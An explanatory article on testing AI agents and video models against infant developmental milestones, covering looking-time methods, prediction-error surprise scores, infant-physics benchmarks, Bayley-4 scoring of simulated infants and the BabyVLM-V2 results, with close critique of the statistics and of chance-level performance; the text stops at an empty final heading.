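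These models did not take Park's test, which requires an agent to start with no language and learn from a caregiver. Their success still weakens the idea behind the test, because they have a far larger vocabulary than any toddler but cannot give a robot a toddler's physical skills. Language is therefore a poor substitute for the other milestones on the list. In practice, teams that use a language model as part of their agent also can no longer run the test.

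Park's idea works better as one demanding milestone among many. A team could show the agent 20 new objects, describe ten as delicious and ten as hot, and record which ones it approaches. A second copy of the agent would hear the descriptions swapped, in case the agent simply prefers objects of a certain colour. An agent that guessed would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time. The team should then try other kinds of description, such as where something is or what will happen after a nap, and report which kinds the agent can use.

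### Rules for choosing a target set

1. Start from the claim. To show that an agent is a good model of infants, include abilities that babies lack at first or later lose. To show general competence, leave those out and spread the targets over as many areas as possible.
2. For each milestone, write down the behaviour, the reference sample and the share of children who show it by the stated age. Where the age comes from an experiment that compared groups, say so.
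3. Check that the agent's body and world make each milestone possible, and publish the ones removed for this reason.
4. Include several milestones from each area, and don't let success in one area count towards another.
5. Avoid making a stage compulsory if healthy children skip it. Test what the stage is supposed to lead to.
6. Write the pass condition before training starts, along with a control that would catch an agent succeeding for the wrong reason.
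7. Set some milestones aside, never replay experience to help the agent pass them, and report every result on them, including the failures. If the agent passes only the milestones its developers worked on, the list has measured their effort more than its development.

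## Testing an agent that cannot speak

Many first-year milestones concern what babies perceive or expect, which they cannot report. Psychologists infer this from behaviour that even very young babies control, mainly where they look and for how long. The same methods can work for an artificial agent without language if something in the agent can serve as an equivalent of looking.

### Four ways to question a baby

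In *preferential looking*, a researcher shows a baby two pictures side by side. If babies consistently look longer at one, they can tell the two apart. If they don't, they may still see the difference but find both pictures equally interesting.

*Habituation* removes some of that ambiguity. The researcher shows the baby the same thing repeatedly until it loses interest, then shows it something else. If the baby starts looking for longer again, it has noticed a change, and if it stays bored, it is treating the new thing as more of the same.

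*Anticipatory eye movement* gives the most direct evidence of prediction, because the baby looks at a place before anything appears there. The SEDRo milestone test in which pictures appear in a regular sequence uses this method.

*Violation of expectation* compares responses to a possible event and an impossible one. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen and either comes out the other side or never reappears. If babies look longer when the ball never reappears, researchers infer that the babies expected it to keep existing.

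### The rod behind the box

Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, used habituation to find out whether babies see a partly hidden object as one thing. They showed 32 babies, about four months old on average, a black rod sliding from side to side behind a wooden block. The block hid the rod's middle, so the babies saw only its two ends moving together.

A curtain opened to start each trial and closed when the baby had looked away for two seconds. The researchers added up the baby's looking time over the first three trials and repeated the display until three trials in a row came to half that total or less. A baby who looked for 30, 24 and 18 seconds at first, 72 in total, kept seeing the display until three trials in a row added up to 36 seconds or less.

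The researchers then took the block away and showed the babies, in turn, a whole rod and two pieces of rod with a 10 cm gap where the block had been. Babies who had perceived one long rod behind the block should be bored by the whole rod and interested in the broken one. Babies who had perceived two short rods should do the opposite.

Babies might simply like broken rods, so half of them formed a comparison group. This group first watched a display in which only the top end of the rod moved, which adults do not see as a single object. Two observers watched each baby through holes in the background without knowing which display was showing. The table gives the increase in looking time from the last trial with the block to the first showing of each test display. Its last row comes from a second experiment, in which another group of 16 babies saw a rod that stayed still.

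| What the babies saw behind the block | Whole rod | Broken rod |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends moving together | +0.6 s | +32.2 s |
| Only the top end moving | +8.2 s | +7.9 s |
| A rod that stayed still | +3.5 s | +4.6 s |

The babies in the first row treated the whole rod as old and the broken rod as new, so they had apparently seen the two ends as one object. The comparison group had no preference. The ends of the stationary rod had the same colour and lined up perfectly, but babies still did not treat them as joined, so movement mattered more than appearance. A follow-up, *Infant perception of object unity from translatory motion in depth*, found that other directions of movement had the same effect, as long as the ends moved together.

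A third experiment showed that babies had not ignored the still rod. After seeing it, they looked longer at two short pieces separated by a gap larger than the block than at a whole rod. Kellman and Spelke concluded that the babies saw the rod continue behind the block but had no definite idea of how.

The evidence has limits. Each group had 16 babies, and another 11 did not finish the first experiment, mostly because they became fussy. The preference for the broken rod was strong the first time babies saw the two test displays and absent the second time.

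### Staging the experiment for a simulated infant

Pothula and colleagues built a version of this scene in SEDRo. The program records where the simulated infant is looking as a separate stream of data, whereas observers of real infants have to judge this by eye. An agent with the senses and experience of a baby under three months should look longer at the whole rod in the test, and an agent with those of a baby over four months should look longer at the broken one. Pothula and colleagues presented the scene as a prototype and gave no results for an agent.

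SEDRo's simulated eyes make the test harder than it seems. In the original experiment, the block covered about 8 degrees of the baby's view from top to bottom, as much as the full width of the simulated infant's sharp vision. An agent that stares at the block sees both ends of the rod only as a blur. To notice that they move together, it has to look from one to the other and remember what it saw, or rely on its coarse peripheral vision.

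The agent must also be able to get bored. A program that moves its eyes only to find food will never habituate to a rod, so its looking time is no evidence of what it perceived. An agent rewarded for learning progress would lose interest once it could predict the rod's movement, as a baby seems to. The test therefore depends on both the agent's perception and its curiosity, so a failure could come from either.

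A researcher can save a software agent at the moment it becomes bored, make two copies, and show one the whole rod and the other the broken rod, so that neither copy's response is affected by the other display. With babies, the researcher can only alternate the order of the displays.

### Prediction error in place of a look

Most video models cannot choose what to look at, so researchers measure how badly the models predict what comes next. The best-known example is V-JEPA, a Meta model that Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. One part of the model turns frames into lists of numbers that summarise their content, and another uses the frames so far to predict the numbers for the frames that follow. The error *E* is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual numbers.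 If the model predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 and the next frames give 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, the differences are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1, and *E* is 0.2.

Researchers call this error *surprise*. Because some scenes are harder to predict than others, they usually compare two videos that are identical except for the impossible event. Xu and Cai (2026), in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, write the score for a pair as

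*S* = *E*(impossible) − *E*(possible).

A pair counts as correct if *S* is above zero, and the model's score is the percentage of pairs it gets right. Here is an invented example with four pairs:

| Pair | Error, possible | Error, impossible | *S* | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball vanishes behind a screen | 0.21 | 0.26 | +0.05 | Yes |
| Toy car passes through a wall | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 | No |
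| Pen floats above the floor | 0.18 | 0.19 | +0.01 | Yes |
| Cube changes shape | 0.40 | 0.47 | +0.07 | Yes |

The model gets three of the four pairs right, a score of 75%. A guesser would score 50% on average and would get at least three pairs right 31% of the time, so this result means very little. Getting 60 of 80 pairs right would also score 75%, but a guesser would do at least that well in fewer than one in 100,000 attempts. The score does not depend on the size of each difference, so the floating pen counts as much as the changing cube, though its difference is a seventh as large.

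The same numbers also show how much the pairing helps. Suppose the model judged each video on its own and called it impossible whenever the error passed a fixed threshold. No threshold would classify more than five of these eight videos correctly, because the ordinary video of the cube has a higher error than three of the impossible ones. A robot in a kitchen never gets a matched pair, so a good score on pairs does not mean it could use its prediction error as an alarm.

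### DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme

The most ambitious use of these methods was Machine Common Sense, a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Defense One's *DARPA wants AI with common sense* (2018) reported at the launch that the programme would last four years, but its evaluators later expected it to end in 2024. Half of the programme concerned systems that learn by reading the web. The other half, according to DARPA's *Machine Common Sense*, concerned systems that learn from experience "like a child" about objects, agents with intentions, and places, and aimed for the common sense of an 18-month-old.

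The teams that tested the systems were separate from those that built them. Moore, Oakes and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Developmental Psychology to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence*, describe the tests designed by one evaluation team, made up largely of developmental psychologists. A system watched short animated scenes and had to signal whether each was plausible. The evaluators gave the builders a program for making practice scenes, but it could produce only plausible ones, and it left out some of the objects and movements in the real test. The evaluators wanted each system to be like a baby who arrives at a laboratory with plenty of experience of objects but none of the experiment.

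In one task, an object crossed a room and, in some scenes, vanished briefly on the way. The evaluators varied four things independently: how the object moved (straight across, towards or away from the viewer, or thrown), whether it vanished, which made the event implausible, whether screens hid part of its path, and whether the object was one the system could have practised on. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 kinds of scene. They made 50 sets of scenes for each task, with different walls, floors and other surface details, so that no system could succeed just because of a particular carpet.

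This design helps locate weaknesses that an overall score cannot. The systems did better on plausible scenes when no screens hid the object, and better with sliding objects than with thrown ones. All of them were also more likely to call a plausible scene implausible than the reverse. A system that called everything implausible would get every impossible scene right and every ordinary one wrong, for an overall score of 50%. The evaluators therefore included scenes in which almost nothing happened, to measure how often each system raised a false alarm.

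The tests could also show whether a system made mistakes like an infant's. Babies notice an object disappearing more readily than one appearing from nowhere, while adults do the opposite, so the evaluators included both kinds of event. By 2022 they had built eight tasks that used a plausibility signal, of about 40 tasks planned in total.

### Infant-level physical reasoning

The Allen Institute for AI released its Infant-Level Physical Reasoning benchmark, InfLevel, in 2022. Weihs and Kembhavi explain in *Is AI smarter than an infant?* that it covers three principles that, according to decades of infant research, babies grasp by four and a half months: objects do not appear or disappear spontaneously, solid objects do not pass through each other, and unsupported objects fall. In one set of four videos, a person puts a pen into a cup with or without a bottom, and the pen either stays or falls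 through. Each outcome is possible with one cup and impossible with the other, so a model with higher error for all falling pens would gain no advantage.

The models of the time could not reliably tell the events apart, and some scored floating objects as more normal than falling ones. In 2025, Garrido and colleagues tested the benchmark on V-JEPA, a model trained on ordinary videos and on none of the tests. On matched pairs, it scored 98% on an older benchmark called IntPhys, 66% on another called GRASP and 62% on InfLevel.

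Garrido and colleagues also ran 20 untrained networks to check how much of the score came from the design of the tests. The untrained networks did not always score 50%. On GRASP's videos about whether an object has support, they got 58%, while a trained V-JEPA got 98%. On InfLevel, a smaller V-JEPA clearly beat the untrained networks on whether objects persist (72% to 53%), but not significantly on gravity or solidity. On IntPhys, V-JEPA still beat chance with much less training data, even with only 128 hours of video. A baby is awake for longer than that in two weeks, but the video came from the internet and the model went through it many times.

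Meta's researchers then made a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), with realistic scenes in which the camera often moves and objects stay out of view for longer. The main set has 253 scenes of four videos each. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by bricks, and it either rolls straight on or changes course. The best prediction-based model, V-JEPA 2, got 57.5% of pairs right, and 56.4% on a separate set whose answers Meta has kept private. Human adults, rating one video at a time, scored 96.4%.

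Other methods have since done much better on the same videos. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) trained simple classifiers, which judged between 55% and 68% of videos correctly, on the internal states of video generators and other video models. *GEOPHYS* (2026) combined several scores based on geometry and picked out the impossible video in 93.3% of pairs. Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* that large commercial models, which can answer a question about a video, also improved.

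| Judge | Task on IntPhys 2 | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, by prediction error | Choose from a pair | 57.5% |
| Classifiers in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* | Judge one video | 55–68% |
| Gemini-4 Argon | Judge one video | 74.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Judge one video | 77.4% |
| *GEOPHYS* | Choose from a pair | 93.3% |
| Human adults | Judge one video | 96.4% |

The commercial models' results are impressive because judging one video is harder than choosing from a pair. But these models learned from a great deal of human writing, including writing about physics, and they answered in words, so their success is not evidence that prediction error can substitute for looking time. Models that rely on prediction error have stayed near chance on IntPhys 2.

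Training on babies' own experience has not helped so far. Xu and Cai trained a small V-JEPA on BabyView, the head-camera recordings described earlier, until it had processed the equivalent of about 1,500 hours of video. It stayed near 50% on one set of physics tests and reached the mid-fifties on IntPhys. Versions trained on millions of internet videos did better, but they were larger and had seen over a hundred times as many clips, so the comparison does not show that the content of the baby videos was the problem.

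### Does a long look mean surprise?

A baby may look longer at an impossible event because it broke a rule of physics or because it looked unusual. Researchers usually make the second explanation less likely by showing babies similar scenes beforehand, and Kellman and Spelke's comparison group served a similar purpose. Age is another complication. Pothula and colleagues list a reversal in babies' preference for new things, sometime between 6 and 12 months, as a milestone. A long look at a broken rod could therefore mean that the rod is new to a baby of one age and familiar to a baby of another.

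Total looking time also leaves out information. Xu and Cai cite a study that found a response to surprising events in where infants looked but not in their total looking time, and another that tracked infants' pupil width from moment to moment.

Novelty is a problem for machines too. A helium balloon that rises when released obeys the laws of physics, but a model that has seen few balloons will predict its motion badly. Weihs and Kembhavi essentially scored models on how far each video differed from what they had seen before, so their measure could not distinguish unusual events from impossible ones.

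Some infant findings are shaky, and so are benchmarks built on them. In 1967, T. G. R. Bower reported that one-month-olds saw a triangle with its middle covered as a complete triangle. Kellman and Spelke tried a similar display with 48 four-month-olds, and those who saw the covered triangle did not treat its visible parts as connected. More recently, a large group of infant laboratories repeated the best-known experiment on whether babies prefer a helpful character to an unhelpful one, and only about half of the babies chose the helper. DARPA's evaluators had included a preference for helpful characters among the abilities to test, but a machine that fails such a test may be no different from a baby.

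### When the error follows the picture

The most damaging evidence against surprise scores comes from *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026). The experiment used videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a hole. In each case, the ball either stopped at the level of the platform or kept falling. Physically, the ball should stop only when there is a platform and keep falling only when there is a hole.

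V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the ball stopped, whether it was over the hole or the platform. This looked like knowledge of physics over the hole, where the ball should fall, but it was wrong over the platform, where the ball should stop. A test with only the hole would have given the model a good score, which is why the four-video designs of InfLevel and IntPhys 2 matter. With a fixed threshold, the model judged 53.9% of videos correctly, but it flagged about 69% of the possible ones as impossible.

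Other changes had unexpected effects on the error. Replacing a clip with one repeated frame often raised it, although a still picture is easy to predict. Changing the colours throughout a clip sometimes lowered it. These results weaken claims based on a single type of event. *LeWorldModel* (2026), for instance, reports that a model's error rose consistently when an object suddenly jumped to another place. Such a jump violates physics, but it also changes the image abruptly. The researchers tested a sudden change of colour for comparison, and Hristov and colleagues found that colour changes can also raise the error of models of this kind.

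Flaws in the videos can have the same effect. Villar-Corrales and colleagues found that a detector with no notion of physics could solve nearly all of the 6,480 pairs in the original IntPhys by spotting traces of splicing in the impossible videos. They released a corrected version. V-JEPA may not have used those traces, but its 98% score on the original videos is no longer good evidence that it understands objects. *PhysTrace* (2026) reports a smaller flaw in IntPhys 2, where the possible and impossible videos are identical in seven of the 506 pairs.

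One remedy is to measure the error only where the violation happens. Xu and Cai marked the place and time of the impossible event in each video and compared the error there with the average over the whole picture. For an early version of their BabyView model, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs (28.7%), though some disagreement was inevitable because that model was close to chance by either measure. The result for a model trained on the SAYCam videos was more informative. On one principle, it got about 80% of pairs right when scored on the whole picture but 54% when scored on the event itself, so most of its apparent success came from elsewhere in the scene.

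Another remedy is to subtract the part of the error that is unrelated to the question. Villar-Corrales and colleagues tested whether a model could match a silent video to the right sound. They measured how well it predicted each sound with and without the video. Suppose the error for one sound is 0.30 with the video and 0.34 without, and for another it is 0.22 and 0.21. The second sound is easier to predict, but the video helps only with the first, so the first is the better match. The correction makes sense, but the model still did poorly. Versions they trained on a shorter schedule scored between 47% and 50%.

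### Watching and doing

Prediction tests leave out action, and a child's knowledge can look quite different when the child has to use it. Infants look longer when a falling object seems to pass through an obstacle, yet two-year-olds reaching for a falling object search below the obstacle, as if it had fallen through. Moore and colleagues take this as a reason to test the same ability by both watching and reaching. An agent that did well at watching and badly at reaching would resemble a toddler, which is what someone modelling children would hope for, but someone who wanted a useful robot would care more about the reaching.

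DARPA's evaluators therefore began adding interactive tasks. In one, the agent sees a reward disappear behind one of two identical screens. To go to the correct side of the room, it must understand that the reward still exists and remember where it went. Guessing works 50% of the time, as with a pair of videos, but a splice or a change of colour is much less likely to reveal the answer. The evaluators gave builders one sample scene for each task and reserved some objects and places for the test.

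An experiment with babies suggests how to combine the two kinds of test. In 2015, Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a toy that seemed to pass through a wall or float in mid-air, then let them play with it. Babies who had seen it pass through the wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it float tended to drop it. A simulated infant with hands could take the same test. If it banged one toy and dropped the other without being rewarded for doing so, its behaviour would show which expectation had failed, which a single number for prediction error cannot show.

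## Scoring an agent against children

Each looking-time test covers one ability. To claim that an agent is as advanced as a five-month-old, a team has to test many abilities, score each one, add up the scores and compare the total with children's totals. Two teams, one in 2022 and one in December 2025, have rebuilt standard infant tests for machines so that they could do at least part of this.

### Rebuilding the Bayley items

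In 2022 Park and colleagues used their VECA toolkit to make virtual versions of all 81 items on the cognitive scale of the Bayley-4. For each item they modelled the objects, had a caregiver character give the instructions, and wrote a program to score it. As in the original, each item is scored 0, 1 or 2, so the maximum total is 162.

A human examiner judges by eye whether a baby has looked at an object, but a program needs an exact rule. Park and colleagues used the *cosine similarity* between the direction of the agent's head and the direction of the object, which is 1 if the two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The agent counts as looking if the value is above 0.95, which means the directions differ by less than about 18 degrees. An object a metre away still counts if it is 33 cm to one side of where the head is pointing. The rule ignores the eyes. It is the same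 for every agent, but an examiner watching a baby might use a different threshold.

To make the total interpretable, Park and colleagues converted it into two scores using the Bayley-4's published tables. The *age equivalent* is the age at which the typical child gets the same total, and the *growth scale value* places the total on a scale that covers all ages. They left out the *scaled score*, which compares a child with others of the same age, because nobody can say exactly how old an agent is.

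Park and colleagues trained two agents for a million steps each. One used IMPALA, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and received its score on the items as its reward. The other received only a curiosity reward for prediction error. A third agent moved at random, for comparison. The trained agents reached an age equivalent of 5 months and a growth value of 477, which the researchers place in the lower 17.88% of the data from human babies.

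### Where the 17.88% comes from

Growth values have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 25, so the agents' score was

(477 − 500) / 25 = −0.92

standard deviations from the mean. In a normal curve, 17.88% of the area lies below −0.92, which matches the published figure.

The 17.88% compares the agents with the test's whole reference sample, not with babies of a particular age. *Bayley-4 GSV Technical Supplement* (Daniel, 2023), written for Pearson, the test's publisher, explains that the mean and standard deviation come from all 1,700 children in the sample, who ranged in age from 16 days to three and a half years. In that sample, 17.88% is about 304 children, and most of them would be young babies. An average five-month-old would have about the same growth value as the agents and would also fall in the "lower 17.88%", although half of the babies her age score lower than she does. The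 percentage therefore depends on how many older children the publisher recruited, and it adds no information beyond the 477.

### What a growth value measures

Growth values come from the *Rasch model*, which describes each child by one number for ability and each item by one number for difficulty. For an item that a child either passes or fails, the chance of passing is

1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

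A child whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance. If the difficulty is two units higher, the chance falls to 12%. Daniel gives the conversion for the cognitive scale as

growth value = 5.401 × ability + 505.1.

The 23-point difference between 477 and 500 therefore equals 4.26 units of ability. On an item that a child at 500 passes half the time, a child at 477 would pass about 1.4% of the time.

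This prediction is reasonable for children because the items have roughly the same order of difficulty for all of them. The order may differ for an agent. It might count blocks but never look for a hidden toy, and still get the same total as a baby. The conversion uses only the total, so it would give both the same growth value, but the model's predictions about single items would be wrong for the agent.

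In the 2023 table, a growth value of 477 corresponds to a total of 32, about a fifth of the available points. A total of 0 corresponds to a growth value of 427, so even an agent that did nothing would score 427. The 2019 table, which was current when Park and colleagues did their work, differs slightly.

### Points for luck

Part of a total score of 32 can come from chance. The published scoring rules for three Bayley-4 items show how much, assuming a guesser always picks one of the cups or cards at random. The rules come from training slides for examiners by Katie Gustafson (2022), a Duke University psychologist who consulted on the test's development.

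| Item | For 2 points | For 1 point | Guesser gets 2 | Guesser gets 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32: Find a block under one of two cups | Find it on both sides in one of two rounds | Find it on one side only | 44% | 50% |
| 37: Find it after the cups swap places | Right 4 times out of 4 | Right 2 or 3 times | 6% | 63% |
| 56: Remember where three cards are | Right 3 times out of 3 | Right once or twice | 4% | 67% |

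On item 56, the examiner asks for each of the three cards once, so a child who points to the same card every time will be right once and get 1 point. These rules work well enough for babies, because a baby who does not understand the game usually will not pick up a cup. A program that acts constantly has many more chances to succeed by luck.

Park and colleagues ran their random agent 100 times on each item, with 1,000 actions in each run. They concluded that every item was possible and that 1 point was much easier to get than 2. This is a useful check that the virtual items work, but it also means a program that has learned nothing can earn points. The agent trained on its scores improved quickly at first, then stalled and ended only marginally better than random behaviour, while the curious agent kept improving. Much of the "five months" may therefore be what any moving body would achieve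 in this simulator.

The pattern of an agent's scores could help tell luck from ability. *A Mokken Scale Analysis of the Bayley-4 Cognitive Scale in Greece* found that, on most items, children rarely got the middle score of 1. An agent whose total came mostly from 1s would not resemble a baby with the same total, and might well be guessing.

### Practising on the exam

Both trained agents practised on the 81 items they were tested on, with one chosen at random for each episode. A child usually sees the three-card task for the first time during the test and gets three tries. An agent that has seen it thousands of times may have learned the answers without learning to remember where things are. One agent's reward was the test score itself, which made this more likely, because the easiest way to increase the reward may be a trick that works only on that item.

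The experiment was a reasonable comparison of learning methods on a hard and varied set of tasks, but to measure development it would have needed items that the agents had never practised. The agents also chose from a six-dimensional set of actions, so they did not have to work out how to control all 82 joint axes of the virtual toddler's body.

The results are over four years old and come from short training runs on modest hardware, so they do not show how well a current agent would do. The problems with the conversion would remain even if an agent scored 162.

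### Where the examiner starts and stops

A Bayley examiner gives a child only some of the 81 items, starting at a point that depends on age, where the items should be very easy. If the child scores 2 on each of the first three, the examiner moves forward; otherwise, the examiner goes back to an earlier starting point. Testing stops after five scores of 0 in a row. The child gets full marks for every item before the starting point and 0 for every item after the stopping point. Daniel confirms that Pearson calculated the reference sample's totals this way, so the conversion tables assume it.

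Park and colleagues added up the agent's scores on all 81 tasks. Suppose an agent gets 2 points on each of the first ten items, 0 on the next five, and 1 on each of twelve items scattered through the rest. Its total is 20 + 12 = 32, which gives a growth value of 477. An examiner starting at the first item would have stopped after item 15, with a total of 20 and a growth value of 469.

The examiner's rules can also inflate an agent's score. One of the starting points is item 33, and a child who masters items 33 to 35 gets 64 points for the 32 items before them. An agent that had practised only those three items could therefore score 70 points, for a growth value of 503, even if it could do none of the earlier items. The rule makes sense for children because those who can do the harder items can nearly always do the easier ones. For an agent, it is safer to give every item and publish every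 score, as long as nobody then looks up the total in a table made with different rules.

### Norms apply only to the original test

The Bayley-4 norms apply only when examiners follow the original procedure. Gustafson warns examiners that if they change the wording, layout or materials, the totals would "not be interpretable using the nationally derived norms". She gives the example of a larger ball, which is easier to kick. Testing an agent in a simulated room, with a program as the examiner, is a much bigger change.

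Some items cannot be transferred directly. Four of the cognitive items depend entirely on a caregiver's report, such as whether the child pretends to drink from an empty cup. The child scores 2 points if the parent gives three or more examples of this kind of play. Park and colleagues rebuilt all 81 items, so they must have replaced the parent's answers with something else.

Children also sometimes refuse to do what the examiner asks. Gustafson tells examiners to reassure parents that every child fails to show some skills on the day, including the children in the reference sample, and that the scoring allows for this. A baby with a total of 32 may therefore be able to do more than its score shows. An agent with the same total is probably closer to its limit, because it doesn't get hungry or refuse a task.

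### Ten tests from the NIH Baby Toolbox

*BabyVLM-V2*, by a team at Boston University and Sony, avoids some of these problems because it does not convert its scores into an age. The team trained a small model from scratch on the SAYCam recordings and evaluated it on the DevCV Toolbox, its set of ten adapted tests.

The model has a vision network with 300 million parameters and a language network with 1.1 billion. The team prepared the recordings as 181,000 short clips with the words spoken during them, 768,000 single frames with speech, and 63,000 sequences of four to eight pictures with accompanying remarks. The sequences were meant to prepare the model for tasks that take several turns. Training took about a week on four graphics cards.

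Finally, the model practised on about 150,000 questions in the same formats as most of the tests. The test questions themselves were new, which improves on VECA, but the kinds of question were not, and the commercial models in the comparison had no such practice. Practice with the format clearly matters, since two larger open models improved considerably when the team gave them the practice questions.

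Several tests changed in important ways:

- In Looking While Listening, the toolbox shows a baby two pictures while a voice names one, and an eye tracker records where the baby looks. In the new version, the model reads an instruction such as "Touch the image of 'foot'" and has to answer A or B. A baby can show that it knows the word without understanding any instruction. A model can fail because it does not know the word or because it does not understand the question.
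- In Visual Delayed Response, a cartoon creature hides behind one of two walls, and after a pause the child shows where it went. Such scenes are rare in home video, so the team used clips in which the baby's head turned and an object left the picture. The model has to say at which edge it disappeared. This tests whether the model can follow an object across the picture, but not whether it remembers something hidden behind a wall.
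- Picture Vocabulary, in which a child touches one of four pictures to match a word, normally adjusts its difficulty to the child's answers and converts them into an ability score for the child's age. The new version reports only the percentage of correct answers.

### What the small model learned

The small model got 63.9% overall, compared with 87.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5, 93.0% for adults and 31.8% for random guessing. The overall figure is the average of these eleven scores:

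| Test | Guessing | Small model | GPT-5 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an object, not its mirror image | 33.3% | 96.4% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| Match an object by its details | 33.3% | 92.8% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Remember which pictures are new | 25.0% | 90.8% | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| Which has more, pasted copies | 50.0% | 99.7% | 88.9% | 98.2% |
| Which has more, real scenes | 50.0% | 60.5% | 86.6% | 96.4% |
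| Count up to 12 objects | 8.3% | 47.3% | 69.1% | 99.1% |
| Pick the picture for a word | 25.0% | 32.4% | 95.0% | 91.8% |
| Say which corner an object is in | 25.0% | 37.8% | 85.2% | 87.3% |
| Where an object left, two choices | 50.0% | 54.6% | 95.1% | 98.2% |
| Where it left, eight choices | 12.5% | 38.1% | 62.9% | 63.6% |
| Same, neighbouring answers also count | 37.5% | 52.5% | 90.1% | 95.5% |

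The small model is nearly perfect at comparing pictures but close to chance at picking the picture that matches a word. A two-year-old would probably show roughly the opposite pattern. The average also counts the test of where an object left three times and the test of which has more twice, because each has more than one version. If all eight tests counted equally, the small model would score 65.8%.

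The mirror-image test may be easier than it looks, because a model could find the right answer without looking at the question's picture. The right answer is an exact copy of that picture and the wrong answers are its mirror image, so the model could pick the odd one out.

The adult scores come from 11 volunteers at the university, who each answered ten questions on most tests. An adult score of 87.3% means 96 right answers out of 110, and could easily have been three points higher or lower with other volunteers. The team found that adults did better on that test if they took more time. On the eight-choice test, adults reached only 63.6%, so 62.9% is as good a score as anyone could expect from a model.

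The best commercial models in the comparison date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Their scores would still be weak evidence about infant-like learning, because commercial models learn from far more than a baby's recordings.

### Why two sets of figures are in circulation

The first version of the paper gave the small model an overall score of 55.2%, and the revised version gives 63.9%. More than half of the increase comes from the mirror-image test, where the score rose from 42.3% to 96.4%.

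The mirror-image score depends heavily on how the team prepared the training data. The usual method keeps a frame only if its CLIP similarity to the speech is high enough. Without filtering, the mirror-image score was 41.8% and the overall score 56.0%. With stricter filtering, they were 99.7% and 67.3%. Training a separate model for each test gave 54.9% on mirror images. Since one test can move by more than 50 points, readers also need to know how much it varies between repeated runs of the same method.

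The filtering results also limit the claim that the model learned from a baby's experience, because choosing the training examples with CLIP, which learned from the internet, added about eight points. But the recordings did help. Models trained on them first did better than models without that training no matter how many practice questions they received, and the difference was largest when they received few.

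Both versions also tested the model on Ego4D, a collection of video from cameras worn by adults. The model scored 41.1% in the first version, compared with 55.2% on the babies' video, and 48.8% compared with 63.9% in the revised version, though the revised discussion still quotes the older figures. The drop is about 15 points in both versions. Adults scored 93.5% on the Ego4D questions and GPT-5 scored 86.7%, so the questions themselves were not much harder. But objects fill 57% of the picture on average in the babies' video and only 4% in the adults', and the model had seen the homes of just three children.

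### Tasks the model had never practised

The team left two of the ten tests out of the practice questions, and the small model scored close to chance on both. One was Looking While Listening, which uses the same words and pictures as the vocabulary test but offers two choices instead of four. The model was barely above chance on the vocabulary test even with practice, so we learn little more from its failure here.

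The other was *subitizing*, which means seeing at a glance how many things there are. The model sees a picture of one to four objects, with a blank picture before and after it, and says how many objects there were. It failed, even though it had learned to count up to 12 objects far better than chance and the test used the same kind of pictures with smaller numbers. This suggests that it had learned to answer one kind of question and had no general idea of number.

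The team also gave the model a few of the toolbox's cartoon items. It got 13 of 24 right on which animal has more, 2 of 6 on counting and 3 of 12 on a test of visual skills. Random guessing would get at least 13 of 24 right about 42% of the time. The model had scored 99.7% on the team's version of the which-has-more test, which used copies of an object pasted onto a black background. Of all these tests, the cartoon items are the closest to what children take, but there are so few that the results show only that the model is far from mastering them.

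These results are strong evidence against treating 63.9% as a measure of general ability. A model trained on infants' recordings might still generalise, because the team expects to improve the training on practice questions, and a model that fails to understand a new question may still have the skill it tests.

### The missing comparison with children

No child has yet taken the DevCV Toolbox. The team plans to give at least three of its tests (vocabulary, where an object exited, and memory) to children through Children Helping Science, a website where families take part in research at home. The children will hear spoken instructions and touch large pictures or, for the video clips, choose an arrow. The team expects the work to take a couple of years.

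Until then, the tests' only reference points are guessing and adult performance. If two-year-olds average 60%, the small model's overall score might be similar to a toddler's. If they average 90%, its score would be closer to a much younger child's, or unlike any child's. The children's scores on each test will be more informative than their average because they will show whether children also find mirror images easy and words hard.

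### Why age equivalents mislead even for children

ISPCTN's *ACT NOW Bayley 4 Training Slides* (2022), from a course for examiners in a research network, describe age equivalents as "not psychometrically sound". They recommend growth scores for comparisons over time, but say age equivalents can be useful with people of very low ability.

One problem is that an age equivalent is based on a total score, which children can reach in different ways. A three-year-old with a total of 32 has serious difficulties, but she differs from a five-month-old with the same total. She may have used her hands and heard people talk for years, and she may fail different items.

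Another problem is that an age equivalent is based on the median child at each age and leaves out how much children vary. Half of all healthy two-year-olds have an age equivalent below two years. A parent told that their two-year-old has an age equivalent of 20 months may think the child is four months behind, when the child may be well within the normal range. Scaled scores avoid this by showing how far a child's score is from the average for their age.

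Children also gain fewer points per month as they get older, so a similar margin of error in points covers more months. In Daniel's tables, a total of 32 has a standard error of 1.9 growth points, so the child's true growth value probably lies between about 473 and 481, which corresponds to totals from 26 to 38. If a typical baby reaches 32 points by five months, she gains about six points a month, and the margin is about one month either way. The average gain is slower after that. Even a child who got every item right at 42 months would have gained only 130 points in 37 months, or 3.5 a month. For a child with 130 points, the margin is about seven points, or two months, although the test is no less precise.

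Growth values work better here because they keep the same unit at every age. By the usual rule, two values near 477 are clearly different only if they are more than about five points apart. That is eight points on the original total, so a team comparing two agents with totals of 32 and 36 could not tell which was better. This margin covers only the test's error with children, and an agent's results may also vary by chance from one training run to the next.

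All of these problems also apply to machines, and there is a further one. A child's age equivalent at least summarises a body, senses and skills that have grown together. An agent may have adult-level vision, crude hands and a million previous attempts at the test, so giving it an age equivalent suggests that it resembles a child of that age in ways nobody has tested.

### A more useful way to report results

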